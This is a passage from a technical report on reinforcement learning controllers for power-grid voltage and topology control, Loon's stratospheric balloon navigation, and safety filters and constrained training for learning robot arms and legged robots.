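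Here ΔL is the change in losses, and O is the sum of the squared line overloads. U is the sum of (V − V_max)(V − V_min) over all buses outside the voltage band, where V is the bus voltage and V_max and V_min are the band's limits.

The voltage penalty in this formula is tiny. A bus at 1.08 adds 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011 to U, for a penalty of about 0.00001. If an action brings that bus back within the band but raises losses by 0.1%, the reward is −1.05. The formula therefore gives a higher score to leaving the voltage too high than to fixing it with slightly higher losses. The bonus of more than 50 for reducing losses without breaking any limits pushes the agent to respect them. This incentive works badly when the two goals conflict, though it works well when the agent can achieve both.

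Reducing losses can conflict with keeping voltages within limits near the top of the band. For the same amount of power, a higher voltage means less current and less heat, so raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.05 per unit cuts losses by about 9%. An agent rewarded for reducing losses can therefore increase its reward by moving voltages toward their upper limit. The learned controller in the NEST office similarly kept the room near the warm edge of its band. Diao and colleagues do not report how much margin remained below the voltage limit.

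The team collected 7,249 snapshots between December 3, 2019 and January 13, 2020. It reports valid commands for 99.41% of them and an average reduction in losses of 3.64%. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside the band. The agent's commands solved the problem in 1,014 of these and reduced it in the other five.

Diao and colleagues call these results numerical simulations, and they never say that the generators followed the commands. A standard power-flow program calculated what each command would have done, so the trial counts as *shadow mode*. It is more informative than shadow mode in a building, because engineers can calculate the steady flows on a grid quite accurately if their model is up to date. But each new snapshot reflected the decisions of the existing controllers, so the agent never had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier commands.

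The test data also overlapped with the training data. The team made two extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If all three copies went into the shuffle, about 96% of the test snapshots had an identical copy in the training set. About 40% of the snapshots are also missing, since one every five minutes would have produced about 12,000 over the period. This may be partly because the training process kept only snapshots for which the power-flow calculation had worked. If so, the record could leave out some of the more difficult conditions.

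The paper also does not compare the agent with conventional optimization. Diao and colleagues emphasize that the agent responds in under 20 milliseconds, but that speed matters little for a controller that acts every five minutes. The team also updated the agent twice a week, which made it harder to check.

In December 2020, Diao and colleagues wrote that a closed-loop pilot was underway, in which commands from RL agents would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but they gave no results from it. Di Shi, who had worked on both Grid Mind and the Jiangsu prototype, later studied the same problem with engineers at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes real-world use as "underexplored", which suggests that the Jiangsu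 pilot had not led to routine closed-loop control.

### Competitions to keep a simulated grid running

Research on topology control developed around the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. Entrants submit an agent that has to keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation change. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the first competition lasted six weeks, used five-minute time steps and had a final test of ten secret scenarios. The methods behind the best entries included RL, hand-written expert systems and tree search, which explores sequences of possible actions. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists further editions through 2023, including one devoted to trust.

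A typical strong agent does nothing while every line is well below its capacity. When a line reaches perhaps 90 or 95% of capacity, the policy proposes a few switching actions. The agent simulates each action and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

Waiting makes sense because switching a healthy grid has little benefit and may create a problem. It also makes learning easier, since the policy has to decide in only a small fraction of the time steps. But a low load reading doesn't guarantee compliance with the N−1 rule, so an agent that watches only the present load may wait until a failure has already overloaded a line.

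The simulator check was essential to the winning entries. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reviews the second competition of 2020, in which four of the top five teams on each track used RL. Every RL agent ran simulations before choosing an action, because its developers "did not totally trust RL only decisions". The policy narrowed a huge list of actions to a short one, and the simulator served as a safety layer. These agents could use the physics of the grid for their predictions, whereas BCOOLER relied on learned networks.

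The check is more reliable in a competition than it would be in a control room, because the agent's simulator uses the same physics as the simulated grid it controls. A real operator's model may contain an outdated line rating or the wrong switch position, so an action that passes the check could still overload equipment.

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compares rule-based and RL agents. It brings them closer to normal practice by adding a strategy for N−1 security and another for returning the grid to its original topology. Returning to that topology presumably makes the agents easier for operators to work with, since operators know it best.

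Even so, the research is still far from use on live grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) calls the field "still in its infancy" and says that developers often adapt their methods to particular competitions. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark whose contributors include RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, reports that existing methods struggle with the complex dynamics and hard limits of real systems. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026) tested agents inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on the same small 14-substation grid as the first competition. A grid that size is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the results give little evidence of how the agents would perform on a national network.

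### What has reached the control room?

Researchers at grid companies have mostly aimed to build agents that advise operators. Staff from RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, co-wrote *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes RL as a way to train agents that suggest actions to control-room operators. Its agent, trained on one well-chosen scenario, ran the 14-bus test grid for a week of simulated time.

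The GridOptions tool is closer to practical use. *HUGO* (2024), which combines RL with a heuristic for finding good topologies, cites a paper on using the tool for "real-world day-ahead congestion management", though the citation is not evidence that GridOptions uses RL. Planning a day ahead gives engineers time to review and reject proposed switches. It also avoids the main difficulty of closed-loop control, which is responding safely when conditions differ from the forecast.

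Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, collected public cases of RL on real energy systems. These include a tuner for four gas turbines, several cooling systems and the coal-fired power stations covered earlier, but no voltage or topology control. They consider both suitable for constrained RL in principle, but for core grid dispatch they recommend conventional optimization or MPC, because a learned policy may occasionally break a limit. They also rule out RL for protective relays, which must isolate a fault within milliseconds, whatever its type and location.

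Utilities do use other kinds of AI, for tasks such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A bad forecast affects the grid only if an operator acts on it, but if one of these utilities let a reinforcement learning policy switch lines directly, it might be unable to explain an outage afterward.

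Several operators often share one connected grid, which creates another risk. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the grid's performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI. Operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected actions of those with it. The simulations were of AI in general, but the same problem could easily arise with topology control, because switching lines in one operator's area can change the flows in its neighbor's. The competitions don't test for this problem because each agent runs on its own.

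### Commands to live lines in Zhejiang

The strongest claim of closed-loop control comes from a pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang province. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the pilot acts on the grid itself. Earlier RL work with Zhejiang's grid company, by Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), dealt with planning future operating conditions.

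On June 12, 2026, a surge in solar output sent power backward from the local grid toward the higher-voltage network. An agent that uses RL ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines. Xinhua reports that this eliminated the reverse flow.

If the account is accurate, the agent performed a form of topology control on live equipment, and the pilot belongs at or near the *supervised trial* stage. Xinhua says the agent responded instantly, which suggests that nobody approved each command, but it does not state this directly. It also does not describe the limits on the agent, how often it acted, or what takes over if it fails.

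The company also reports that the rate of local renewable energy consumption rose by about 32% from a year earlier. New solar panels or sunnier weather could account for some of the increase. Stopping hydropower to make room for solar may not increase renewable energy use unless the stations can store the water and generate later.

A county is a sensible place for such a pilot because the larger grid can usually supply the missing power if the agent stops too many hydropower units. A transmission grid has much less outside power to draw on, and a mistake there could cut power to many counties.

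## How did Loon's balloons learn to navigate safely?

Loon trained a policy in simulation, put a safety layer around it, and then used it to navigate balloons in the stratosphere, about twice as high as passenger planes fly. Loon, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used the balloons to provide internet access in places that were hard to serve from the ground. By late 2020 the learned policy was part of the fleet's normal operations, a stage none of the transmission-grid projects has reached.

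### Steering with only up and down

A Loon balloon drifts with the wind and can't propel itself sideways. Winds at different altitudes blow in different directions, so a controller can steer the balloon by choosing its altitude. Every few minutes, the controller makes the balloon rise, sink or hold its altitude. The goal, known as *station-keeping*, is to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground.

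According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google later released, the balloon has an inner bag of buoyant gas, such as helium, and an outer envelope of air. Pumping more air into the envelope makes the balloon heavier, so it sinks. Releasing air makes it rise and takes almost no energy. Solar panels charge a battery during the day, and at night the pump and the communications equipment must both run on it.

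The controller has to plan far ahead, because a wind that carries the balloon toward the station now may carry it past the station a few hours later. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts the number of possible command sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰, which corresponds to three choices every three minutes for two days. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped write the conventional controller that the learned one replaced.

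The controller also has to work with incomplete wind information, because a balloon measures the wind only at its own position and forecasts for other altitudes can be wrong. Loon therefore corrected the forecast with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from nearby measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. If the forecast at the balloon's altitude is 10 meters per second but the balloon measures 7, the method lowers the forecast by nearly 3 just above and below the balloon, and by less at altitudes further away, where its uncertainty is greater. The policy receives the corrected winds at a fixed set of altitudes, a measure of their uncertainty, and the balloon's condition, including its battery charge.

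BCOOLER, the chiller-plant controller, used uncertainty to discard commands that might break a limit. In a balloon, a wrong wind forecast mostly affects coverage. The safety limits concern altitude, pressure and battery charge, which are much easier to measure than the wind 2 km below, so they were probably easier to enforce than many of the observation constraints in buildings.

### A reward for staying in range

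Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) summarize the reward in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*. The policy receives credit for every step within 50 km of the station. Beyond that distance the reward falls off exponentially, so a balloon 200 km away still increases its reward by moving closer. Another term discourages unsafe use of power.

The policy has no reason to aim for the center, because every position inside the circle counts equally. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, show a case in which StationSeeker, Loon's conventional controller, steered its balloon straight for the center, and the wind then pushed it out. The learned policy kept its balloon near the edge, where it stayed in range longer. Staying near the edge is fairly harmless here, since a balloon that drifts past 50 km only provides worse service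 for a while.

Learned policies also save battery power for the night. In the afternoon, they use solar power to pump air into the balloon, which makes it sink. After dark, the balloon can rise by releasing that air, which uses hardly any battery power.

Loon's learning algorithm was a form of *distributional Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the average future reward from each action. The distributional version estimates the whole range of possible outcomes. Loon's variant, QR-DQN, represents that range by N values, θ₁ to θ_N, for each action a in state s, running from bad outcomes to good ones. In the standard form of the algorithm, the controller then picks the action with the highest average:

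$$Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i(s,a)$$

A policy that chooses actions by their average outcome isn't cautious, even if it has estimated how bad the outcomes could be. If sinking usually works well but occasionally drains the battery, the policy will still sink whenever doing so has the better average outcome. The balloons therefore still needed separate protection.

Candido reports that the policy learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours, or thousands of years. Loon's real balloons had flown about one million hours by mid-2019. The training used Loon's own simulator, and Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reports that the researchers augmented the wind data. Similarly, the public simulator uses a neural network trained on historical weather to generate new wind patterns as the forecast, then adds random noise to produce the "true" wind.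 The policy therefore can't succeed by memorizing particular winds or relying completely on the forecast.

### What the safety layer did

Candido says a "safety assurance layer" surrounded the neural network so that it would always drive safely, but he doesn't list the layer's rules. The public simulator's own safety layer is a more concrete example, though its thresholds may differ from those Loon used in flight.

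The documentation lists four critical failures: running out of power, flying too low, superpressure that is too high, and superpressure that is too low. Superpressure is the difference between the pressure inside and outside the balloon's envelope. The envelope can burst if superpressure is too high and may collapse if it is too low.

Sinking is usually the riskier command. The pump lowers the balloon by adding air, which drains the battery and, once the envelope has fully stretched, raises the pressure. Releasing air to rise is dangerous mainly when the pressure is already low.

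According to Pasetsky and colleagues, the simulator disables the pump when the battery charge drops below 2.5%, so the balloon can't sink until the charge is above 5% again. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the pump from repeatedly switching on and off. The simulator also sets an altitude range of 15.4 to 19.1 km.

The rule protects the battery but limits steering. If the useful winds are below the balloon, it may have to drift the wrong way until sunrise. Even with the pump off, the communications equipment keeps draining the battery. A factory interlock can halt a machine, but the wind keeps moving a balloon whatever the safety layer does. The documentation describes all four failures as only "partially protected" and warns that they can still happen in extreme conditions.

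The simulator's safety layer was not enough to protect a balloon from an unsuitable controller. Pasetsky and colleagues tested a planning method that samples many random variations of a plan and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. With this method, 92 of 1,000 simulated flights ended early because the balloon over-pressurized. With Loon's learned policy, none of the same 1,000 flights ended early.

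The public simulator builds the battery rule into the balloon's behavior, so a policy trained there learns with the rule in place. Candido doesn't say whether Loon trained its flight policy this way. In that simulator, Loon's policy triggered the battery rule an average of 22 times per two-day flight. If each count is one three-minute step, the rule was active for a little over an hour, or about 2% of the flight. The power term in the reward had evidently not taught the policy to stay clear of the threshold.

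The location of the safety layer also matters. Loon ran the policy in a data center, and *Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a patent application, describes a server that stores the trained network. Commands had to reach the balloon over a communications link, so a safety layer would have to run on the balloon to turn off a running pump if the link failed. Candido doesn't say where Loon's layer ran.

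### Peru and the Pacific

Loon first tested a learned policy in flight in July 2019, over Peru. One balloon used the policy and a nearby balloon used StationSeeker, and no one intervened in either flight. The learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target, a device on the ground that measures mobile service, throughout the test. This was a good first check that the policy worked outside the simulator, but with only two balloons, luck with the wind could explain much of the difference.

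The second test was much larger. For 39 days, a newer policy called Perciatelli44 navigated a group of balloons over the equatorial Pacific. They flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total, with about three balloons in the air at a time on average. Loon chose a location where StationSeeker was known to perform extremely well, so the policy was compared against a strong baseline.

Candido reports that the learned policy kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker moved its balloons quickly toward the target, but they often overshot it and had to turn back. The learned policy moved its balloons less and let them stay anywhere inside the circle. The power it saved was available for the communications equipment that the balloons were flown to carry.

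Candido doesn't give the percentage of time the balloons stayed in range. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuler, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Loon's flights stayed within 50 km of their target about 55% of the time, and AI Business gives an average of 40.5% for StationSeeker. Both figures could come from simulations. The 40.5% figure in particular seems too low for the Pacific site, since a controller that was out of range more than half the time would hardly have been performing superbly.

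Candido also doesn't report how often the safety layer overrode a command, or whether StationSeeker was available as a backup controller, so how much the policy itself contributed to safety is unknown.

The Pacific site also had the advantage of persistent winds. In a commentary, Scott Osprey, an atmospheric physicist at Oxford, pointed out that winds above the equator follow particular patterns that last for several months a year. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* quotes his warning that the system might "struggle to achieve the same success at other locations". StationSeeker flew in the same winds, so the comparison between the controllers is still fair, but it gives little evidence of how either would perform at higher latitudes. Loon's later use of the policy doesn't settle the question, because the fleet it controlled in *How to Drive a Balloon* was over Kenya, which is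 also on the equator.

Loon moved the policy into normal operations after the Pacific test, and Candido says the change was unusually quick and smooth. He believes it was the first use of RL in a production aerospace system. It counts as standing operation under this report's stages, though it was brief because Loon closed in 2021.

### Did the balloons need reinforcement learning?

The task suited RL because the controller has only three commands to choose from, and the balloon moves slowly enough to allow minutes for each choice. One policy can serve a whole fleet, so Loon didn't need to train a separate one for each balloon. Loon also had a simulator built on years of flying. And a mistake over the open ocean is much less likely to hurt anyone than a mistake in a chemical plant.

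Candido's main technical argument for RL is that it does the heavy computation in advance, during training. A trained network then needs only one quick calculation per decision, whereas searching through possible command sequences during a flight takes a lot of computation.

Pasetsky and colleagues challenge this argument with an MPC controller. It plans 12 hours ahead, starting from about 100 rough plans. It takes the best of these, improves it by repeatedly adjusting the commands in whichever direction lowers the predicted cost, and makes a new plan every 72 minutes. The cost of each future step is:

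$$c=x^2+y^2+2500\left[1-\sigma\!\left(100\left(\tfrac{E}{E_{\max}}-0.1\right)\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x and y are the balloon's distances east and north of the station in kilometers, and E/E_max is the battery charge as a fraction of its maximum. The battery term is about 300 at 12% charge, 1,250 at 10% and 2,200 at 8%. The planner therefore starts to save power well before the safety layer would disable the pump at 2.5%. Its model also includes this cutoff, so it can predict that a plan will leave the balloon without control.

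The battery term is still a penalty, not a strict limit. It can't exceed 2,500, which is the cost of being 50 km from the station. Moving a balloon from 100 to 80 km away lowers the distance cost by 3,600, so the planner may choose that move even if it nearly empties the battery.

Over 10,000 simulated flights, the two controllers compared as follows:

| | MPC | Loon's learned policy |
|---|---|---|
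| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Battery-rule violations per two-day flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The learned policy computes commands over 100 times faster, but MPC's eighth of a second is negligible when commands are three minutes apart. MPC also scored higher on the reward the learned policy was trained to maximize, so its advantage didn't come from pursuing a different goal.

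The comparison gives MPC one advantage, because its default version plans with the same balloon physics that the simulator uses, while Loon's policy had trained in a different simulator. On a real balloon, MPC's model would be less accurate. But MPC also won with a much cruder model of the balloon, so this advantage can't explain the whole gap. The learned policy did better than MPC when errors in the wind forecast were more than about three times their usual size. MPC treats its estimate of the wind as certain, which is a serious weakness when the estimate is badly wrong.

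These results all come from simulation, and nobody has reported flying the two controllers side by side. Still, they suggest that Loon's success over StationSeeker showed that RL could beat good hand-written rules but left open whether it could beat a good planner. Yokogawa's comparison with manual valve control left a similar question open.

Loon's closure is not much evidence for or against its navigation policy. An editor's note added to Candido's post mentions the closure without giving a reason, and Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* attributes it to the cost of development. Better steering may reduce the number of balloons needed to cover an area, but the service would still be unprofitable if its other costs were too high. The closure also cut short the operating record, so there is no way to know how the policy would have handled several years of unusual winds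 and aging balloons. Outsiders could test the policy only because Loon published its flight data and Google released both controllers with the simulator.

Researchers have since continued this work on a smaller scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* (2023), Jeger, Lawrance and colleagues trained a policy to steer an autonomous balloon between target positions, and flew prototypes indoors and outdoors. These navigation tests were far shorter than the flights of Loon's balloons, which typically lasted months.

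## How are learning robots kept from harmful force, collisions and falls?

Engineers protect learning robots mainly with fast software between the policy and the motors. For legged robots, they also build limits into training. Both approaches can keep joint angles and motor torques within range. Collisions with moving objects are harder to prevent, and a robot can stay within every limit and still fall over. The hardware results in this section come from laboratories and supervised tests, not from routine operation.

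Loon's policy made its early mistakes in a simulator, but robot arms often learn on real hardware because it is difficult to simulate how a connector slides into a socket or how a cable bends. So the arm has to be safe even early in training, when its commands are close to random.

### Limits on position and speed

The simplest protection is a *workspace box*, a region that the robot's hand may not leave. If the policy sends a target outside the box, the software replaces it with the nearest point inside. A box whose floor is 1 cm above the table keeps the hand from hitting the table, but the elbow can still hit something. Engineers therefore also limit the angle and speed of each joint, and sometimes the position of other parts of the arm.

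*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 limits for a seven-joint arm that plays air hockey. Fourteen keep the joints within their ranges, with an upper and a lower limit for each. Two set the highest and lowest positions of the hand, which holds the mallet, and three keep the hand away from the edges of the table. The last two restrict the heights of the elbow and the shoulder.

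None of these limits restricts force. An arm plugging a connector into a circuit board can bend the pins without leaving its box or exceeding its speed limit.

### Capping the force

*SERL* (2024) describes a software package for training robot arms on real hardware. Its policy chooses a target position for the hand ten times a second, and a low-level controller pulls the hand toward that target, updating its commands 1,000 times a second. The controller acts like a spring with a damper, an approach known as compliant or impedance control:

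$$F=k_p\,e+k_d\,\dot e+F_{\text{other}}$$

Here e is the gap between the target and the hand's actual position, and ė is how fast the gap is changing. The stiffness is k_p, the damping is k_d, and F_other covers planned forces and corrections for the arm's own motion.

Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per meter and the hand is resting on a table. If the policy sets a target 1 cm below the surface, the hand presses down with 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water. A target 20 cm below the surface would produce 200 newtons. The controller prevents this by moving the target to within a maximum distance Δ of the hand. If Δ is 1 cm, the steady force from the spring stays at or below 10 newtons wherever the policy puts the target.

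Contact force is normally an observation constraint because it depends on what the hand is touching. Capping the gap turns it into an action constraint, which the software can enforce without a force sensor or a model of the object.

Capping the gap in the fast controller avoids the drawbacks of two alternatives. A softer spring would have made the arm less accurate. Restricting the policy to tiny movements would have made learning far too slow, because delicate parts may require a Δ measured in micrometers. With the cap, the hand keeps moving when nothing is in the way, and the permitted target moves with it. Even a Δ of 0.1 mm therefore allows up to 1 cm of travel in the 100 control steps between two policy commands.

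The actual cap is higher than the 10 newtons in the example, because the damping term can add up to 2k_dΔf, where f is the controller's frequency. With a damping of 50 newton-seconds per meter (an invented value), that is another 1,000 newtons. Such a force is unlikely because the gap would have to jump from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, and the software smooths the target.

Capping the gap also does little to limit the force of impacts. If a moving arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a hard object at half a meter per second and stops within 5 milliseconds, the average force is 300 newtons. A robot that works near people or fragile objects therefore needs a speed limit as well.

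In the developers' tests of the package, a Franka Panda arm learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes, to route a cable through a clip in 31 minutes, and to move an object between two bins and back in 105 minutes. Training for each task started from 20 human demonstrations. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. This is strong evidence of reliability, though a policy that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 100 successes in a row.

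### A person with a 3D mouse

HIL-SERL extends this system with live human corrections. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator watched the arm during training and took over with a 3D mouse when the policy got stuck or was heading for a state it couldn't recover from. The operator's commands became training data. The operator stepped in often at first, then less as the policy improved.

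The imitation policies in this table learned from the same amount of human data, without trial and error:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
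| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

The abstract gives the training time as 1 to 2.5 hours, which leaves out the timing belt.

The human and the force cap protect against different problems. A person takes a few tenths of a second to react, and by then the policy has sent several more commands and a stiff arm could have bent a pin. The force cap acts within a millisecond, but it can't detect when the arm is about to knock over a tower of blocks.

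The reward was for completing the task, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements in grasping tasks, and had no term for force. It still encouraged some gentleness, because pressing slightly too hard could tilt the memory card in the gripper and make the attempt fail. But a policy trained this way might press much harder if someone removed the cap.

The main evidence that the arm caused no serious damage is that the computer started up after the robot assembled parts of the motherboard. This is a reasonable check for parts this delicate, but it doesn't measure the forces.

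Fast tasks had less of this protection. In the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, the policy commanded forces directly instead of target positions, so there was no gap between target and actual position to limit. The team also decided against live corrections in the Jenga task because a person couldn't usefully correct a whip in motion. In such tasks, safety depends more on limiting the forces the policy may command and keeping people out of the robot's reach.

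### The smallest safe change

A *control barrier function* measures how far the robot is from a forbidden region. The function h is positive in the safe region and zero at its boundary. A barrier filter then looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's command u_π while preventing h from falling too fast:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(s)$$

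Suppose h is the distance between a robot's hand and a wall, and α is 2 per second. The hand may approach at up to 20 cm per second when it is 10 cm away, but at only 2 cm per second when it is 1 cm away. If the policy asks for 5 cm per second, the filter does nothing at 10 cm and slows the hand at 1 cm. The filter doesn't slow movement parallel to the wall.

Real motors control acceleration, not speed, so the filter also has to allow for braking. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use this rule to keep a joint angle q below its upper limit q₊:

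$$\ddot q\le-\lambda\,\dot q+\frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_+-q)$$

The team tunes λ and ζ for each robot. For example, with λ = 10 per second and ζ = 1, a joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) below its limit and approaching it at 0.5 radians per second has a permitted acceleration of −5 + 2.5 = −2.5 radians per second squared, so it has to brake. At 0.1 radians per second, it may still speed up slightly.

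Muraccioli and colleagues tested the filter on a Kinova arm with a publicly available policy that had learned without any constraints. In normal operation, the arm moved back and forth between two points 20 cm apart, and the filter did not measurably change its path. The team then started the arm from a position the policy had not started from in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's own safety interlock, which shut the arm down. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

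A safety filter can keep a robot safe but stop it from doing its job. Chen, Mestres and colleagues explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) that filtering can trap a robot in an endless loop or at a point where it should not stop. For example, if the target is directly behind a round obstacle, the policy may keep commanding the robot straight ahead while the filter cancels that motion, so the robot does not move. They reduced the problem by optimizing the controller and the filter together, but tested this only in numerical experiments.

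Moving obstacles are more dangerous than stationary ones. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) points out that a filter based on geometry is "only as current as its hazard estimate". If the filter uses the position of a person's hand from half a second ago, it may steer the robot into the hand.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in a simple simulation with ten obstacles moving in circles at up to half the robot's top speed. With their own safety method, the robot reached its target without a collision in every run when it knew the obstacles' exact speeds. The success rate fell to 93% when the robot estimated the speeds from noisy position readings, and to 55% when it assumed that the obstacles weren't moving. When the obstacles could move faster than the robot, some collisions happened even with exact information.

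### Learning air hockey within limits

Liu and colleagues' method, called ATACOM, changes what the policy's commands mean, so that the policy has no unsafe commands to choose from. It writes each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a variable μ for the remaining margin:

$$k(s)+\mu=0,\qquad \mu\ge0$$

The states that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. ATACOM lets the robot move only along this surface, so any movement toward a limit uses up some of the margin. ATACOM also makes the margin shrink more slowly as the margin approaches zero. A command for full speed to the right therefore moves the mallet quickly in the middle of the table and hardly at all next to the right-hand edge. In theory, every action the learning algorithm chooses in this altered space is safe, even a random one.

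In a simulated drone test, ATACOM was safer than a barrier filter, especially under random disturbances. Liu and colleagues explain that ATACOM adjusts commands as the drone approaches a boundary, whereas the filter intervenes only after a violation. Their description of the filter is slightly misleading, because it intervenes when a command violates the barrier condition, which can happen well before the drone reaches the boundary. The result may therefore depend partly on how the team tuned each method.

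The real air hockey robot shows why learning on hardware can be worthwhile. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of its simulated shots but only 12% of its shots on the real table, where the arm and puck behaved slightly differently. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the real table for 3,000 shots over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. The policy was worse after 500 shots, but by the end it scored on 71%. A conventional planning method scored on 30%, although it hit the puck harder. Unlike the planner, the learned policy adjusted to the uneven airflow on the right side of the table.

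Liu and colleagues report that the largest constraint violation was close to zero in the evaluation shots, 100 of which followed every 500 training shots. Violations during training would be more informative, because the policy explores more then.

ATACOM's guarantee also depends on assumptions that real robots meet only approximately. It requires an accurate model of the arm, and it treats control as continuous, although this robot received new commands only 50 times a second. In simulated air hockey, 0.1% of training episodes included a violation even with an accurate model, and violations became more common when the model overstated the arm's top speed. ATACOM also assumes that a safe command always exists, which may not be true when a robot is caught between two moving obstacles. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up, tests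 an extended version only in simulation.

### Why walking robots usually learn in simulation

A walking robot will fall many times while it learns, and each fall can damage it, whereas an arm bolted to a table can miss thousands of shots without harm. Some teams have trained four-legged robots directly on hardware with algorithms that need little data, but most train in simulation and then transfer the policy to the robot.

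Another reason to train in simulation is the amount of data needed. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained each walking policy for 1.6 billion time steps. At 100 commands per second, that is about six months of nonstop walking, but the main part of the training took about a day in simulation. To prepare the policy for real hardware, they varied the simulated ground friction, motor friction, sensor noise and control delay.

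Violations in a simulator do no harm, so Kim and colleagues could train their policy there under 11 constraints. Several protect the robot, including limits on the angle, speed and torque of each joint, on ground contact by any part of the body except the feet, and on how far the body tilts or sinks. Others shape how the robot walks, such as how high it lifts its feet. The training method adds a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches a constraint's threshold. If the policy is far over the threshold, the method starts from a looser one based on the policy's current performance.

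The main benefit was less engineering work. Similar projects had used 6 to 14 reward terms, which engineers can spend months balancing. Kim and colleagues used three, and changed only one reward coefficient across seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. Those included Boston Dynamics' Atlas and two versions of ANYbotics' ANYmal, but the real-world tests used only Raibo and Mini-cheetah, so the results are not evidence about the controllers that Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics sell.

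On hardware, the policies crossed stairs, loose planks, a moving cart and slippery hills. The team checked three of the constraints against about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for joint torque, all well below the threshold of 0.025.

These thresholds apply only on average. If each cost is the average share of Raibo's 12 joints outside their range, a torque cost of 0.002 over 25 minutes equals one joint exceeding its torque limit for 36 seconds. That may be harmless if the limit includes a safety margin. The team didn't check body contact on hardware because the robot's sensors couldn't detect it directly, so these numbers don't measure falls.

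The constraints also applied to the real robot only indirectly. Kim and colleagues imposed them while training a "teacher" policy, which was given information a real robot can't measure, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors, and ran the student on the robot. The student therefore satisfies the constraints only as far as it imitates the teacher accurately.

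### Taking away future rewards

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", found a simpler way to train with constraints. Whenever the simulated robot breaks a limit, it loses a fraction δ of all its future rewards:

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is roughly the largest recent violation of that limit, and p_i is the largest fraction of its future rewards the robot can lose. If p_i is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum, the robot loses 12.5% of those rewards. If the violation continues for ten steps, the losses compound to about 74%.

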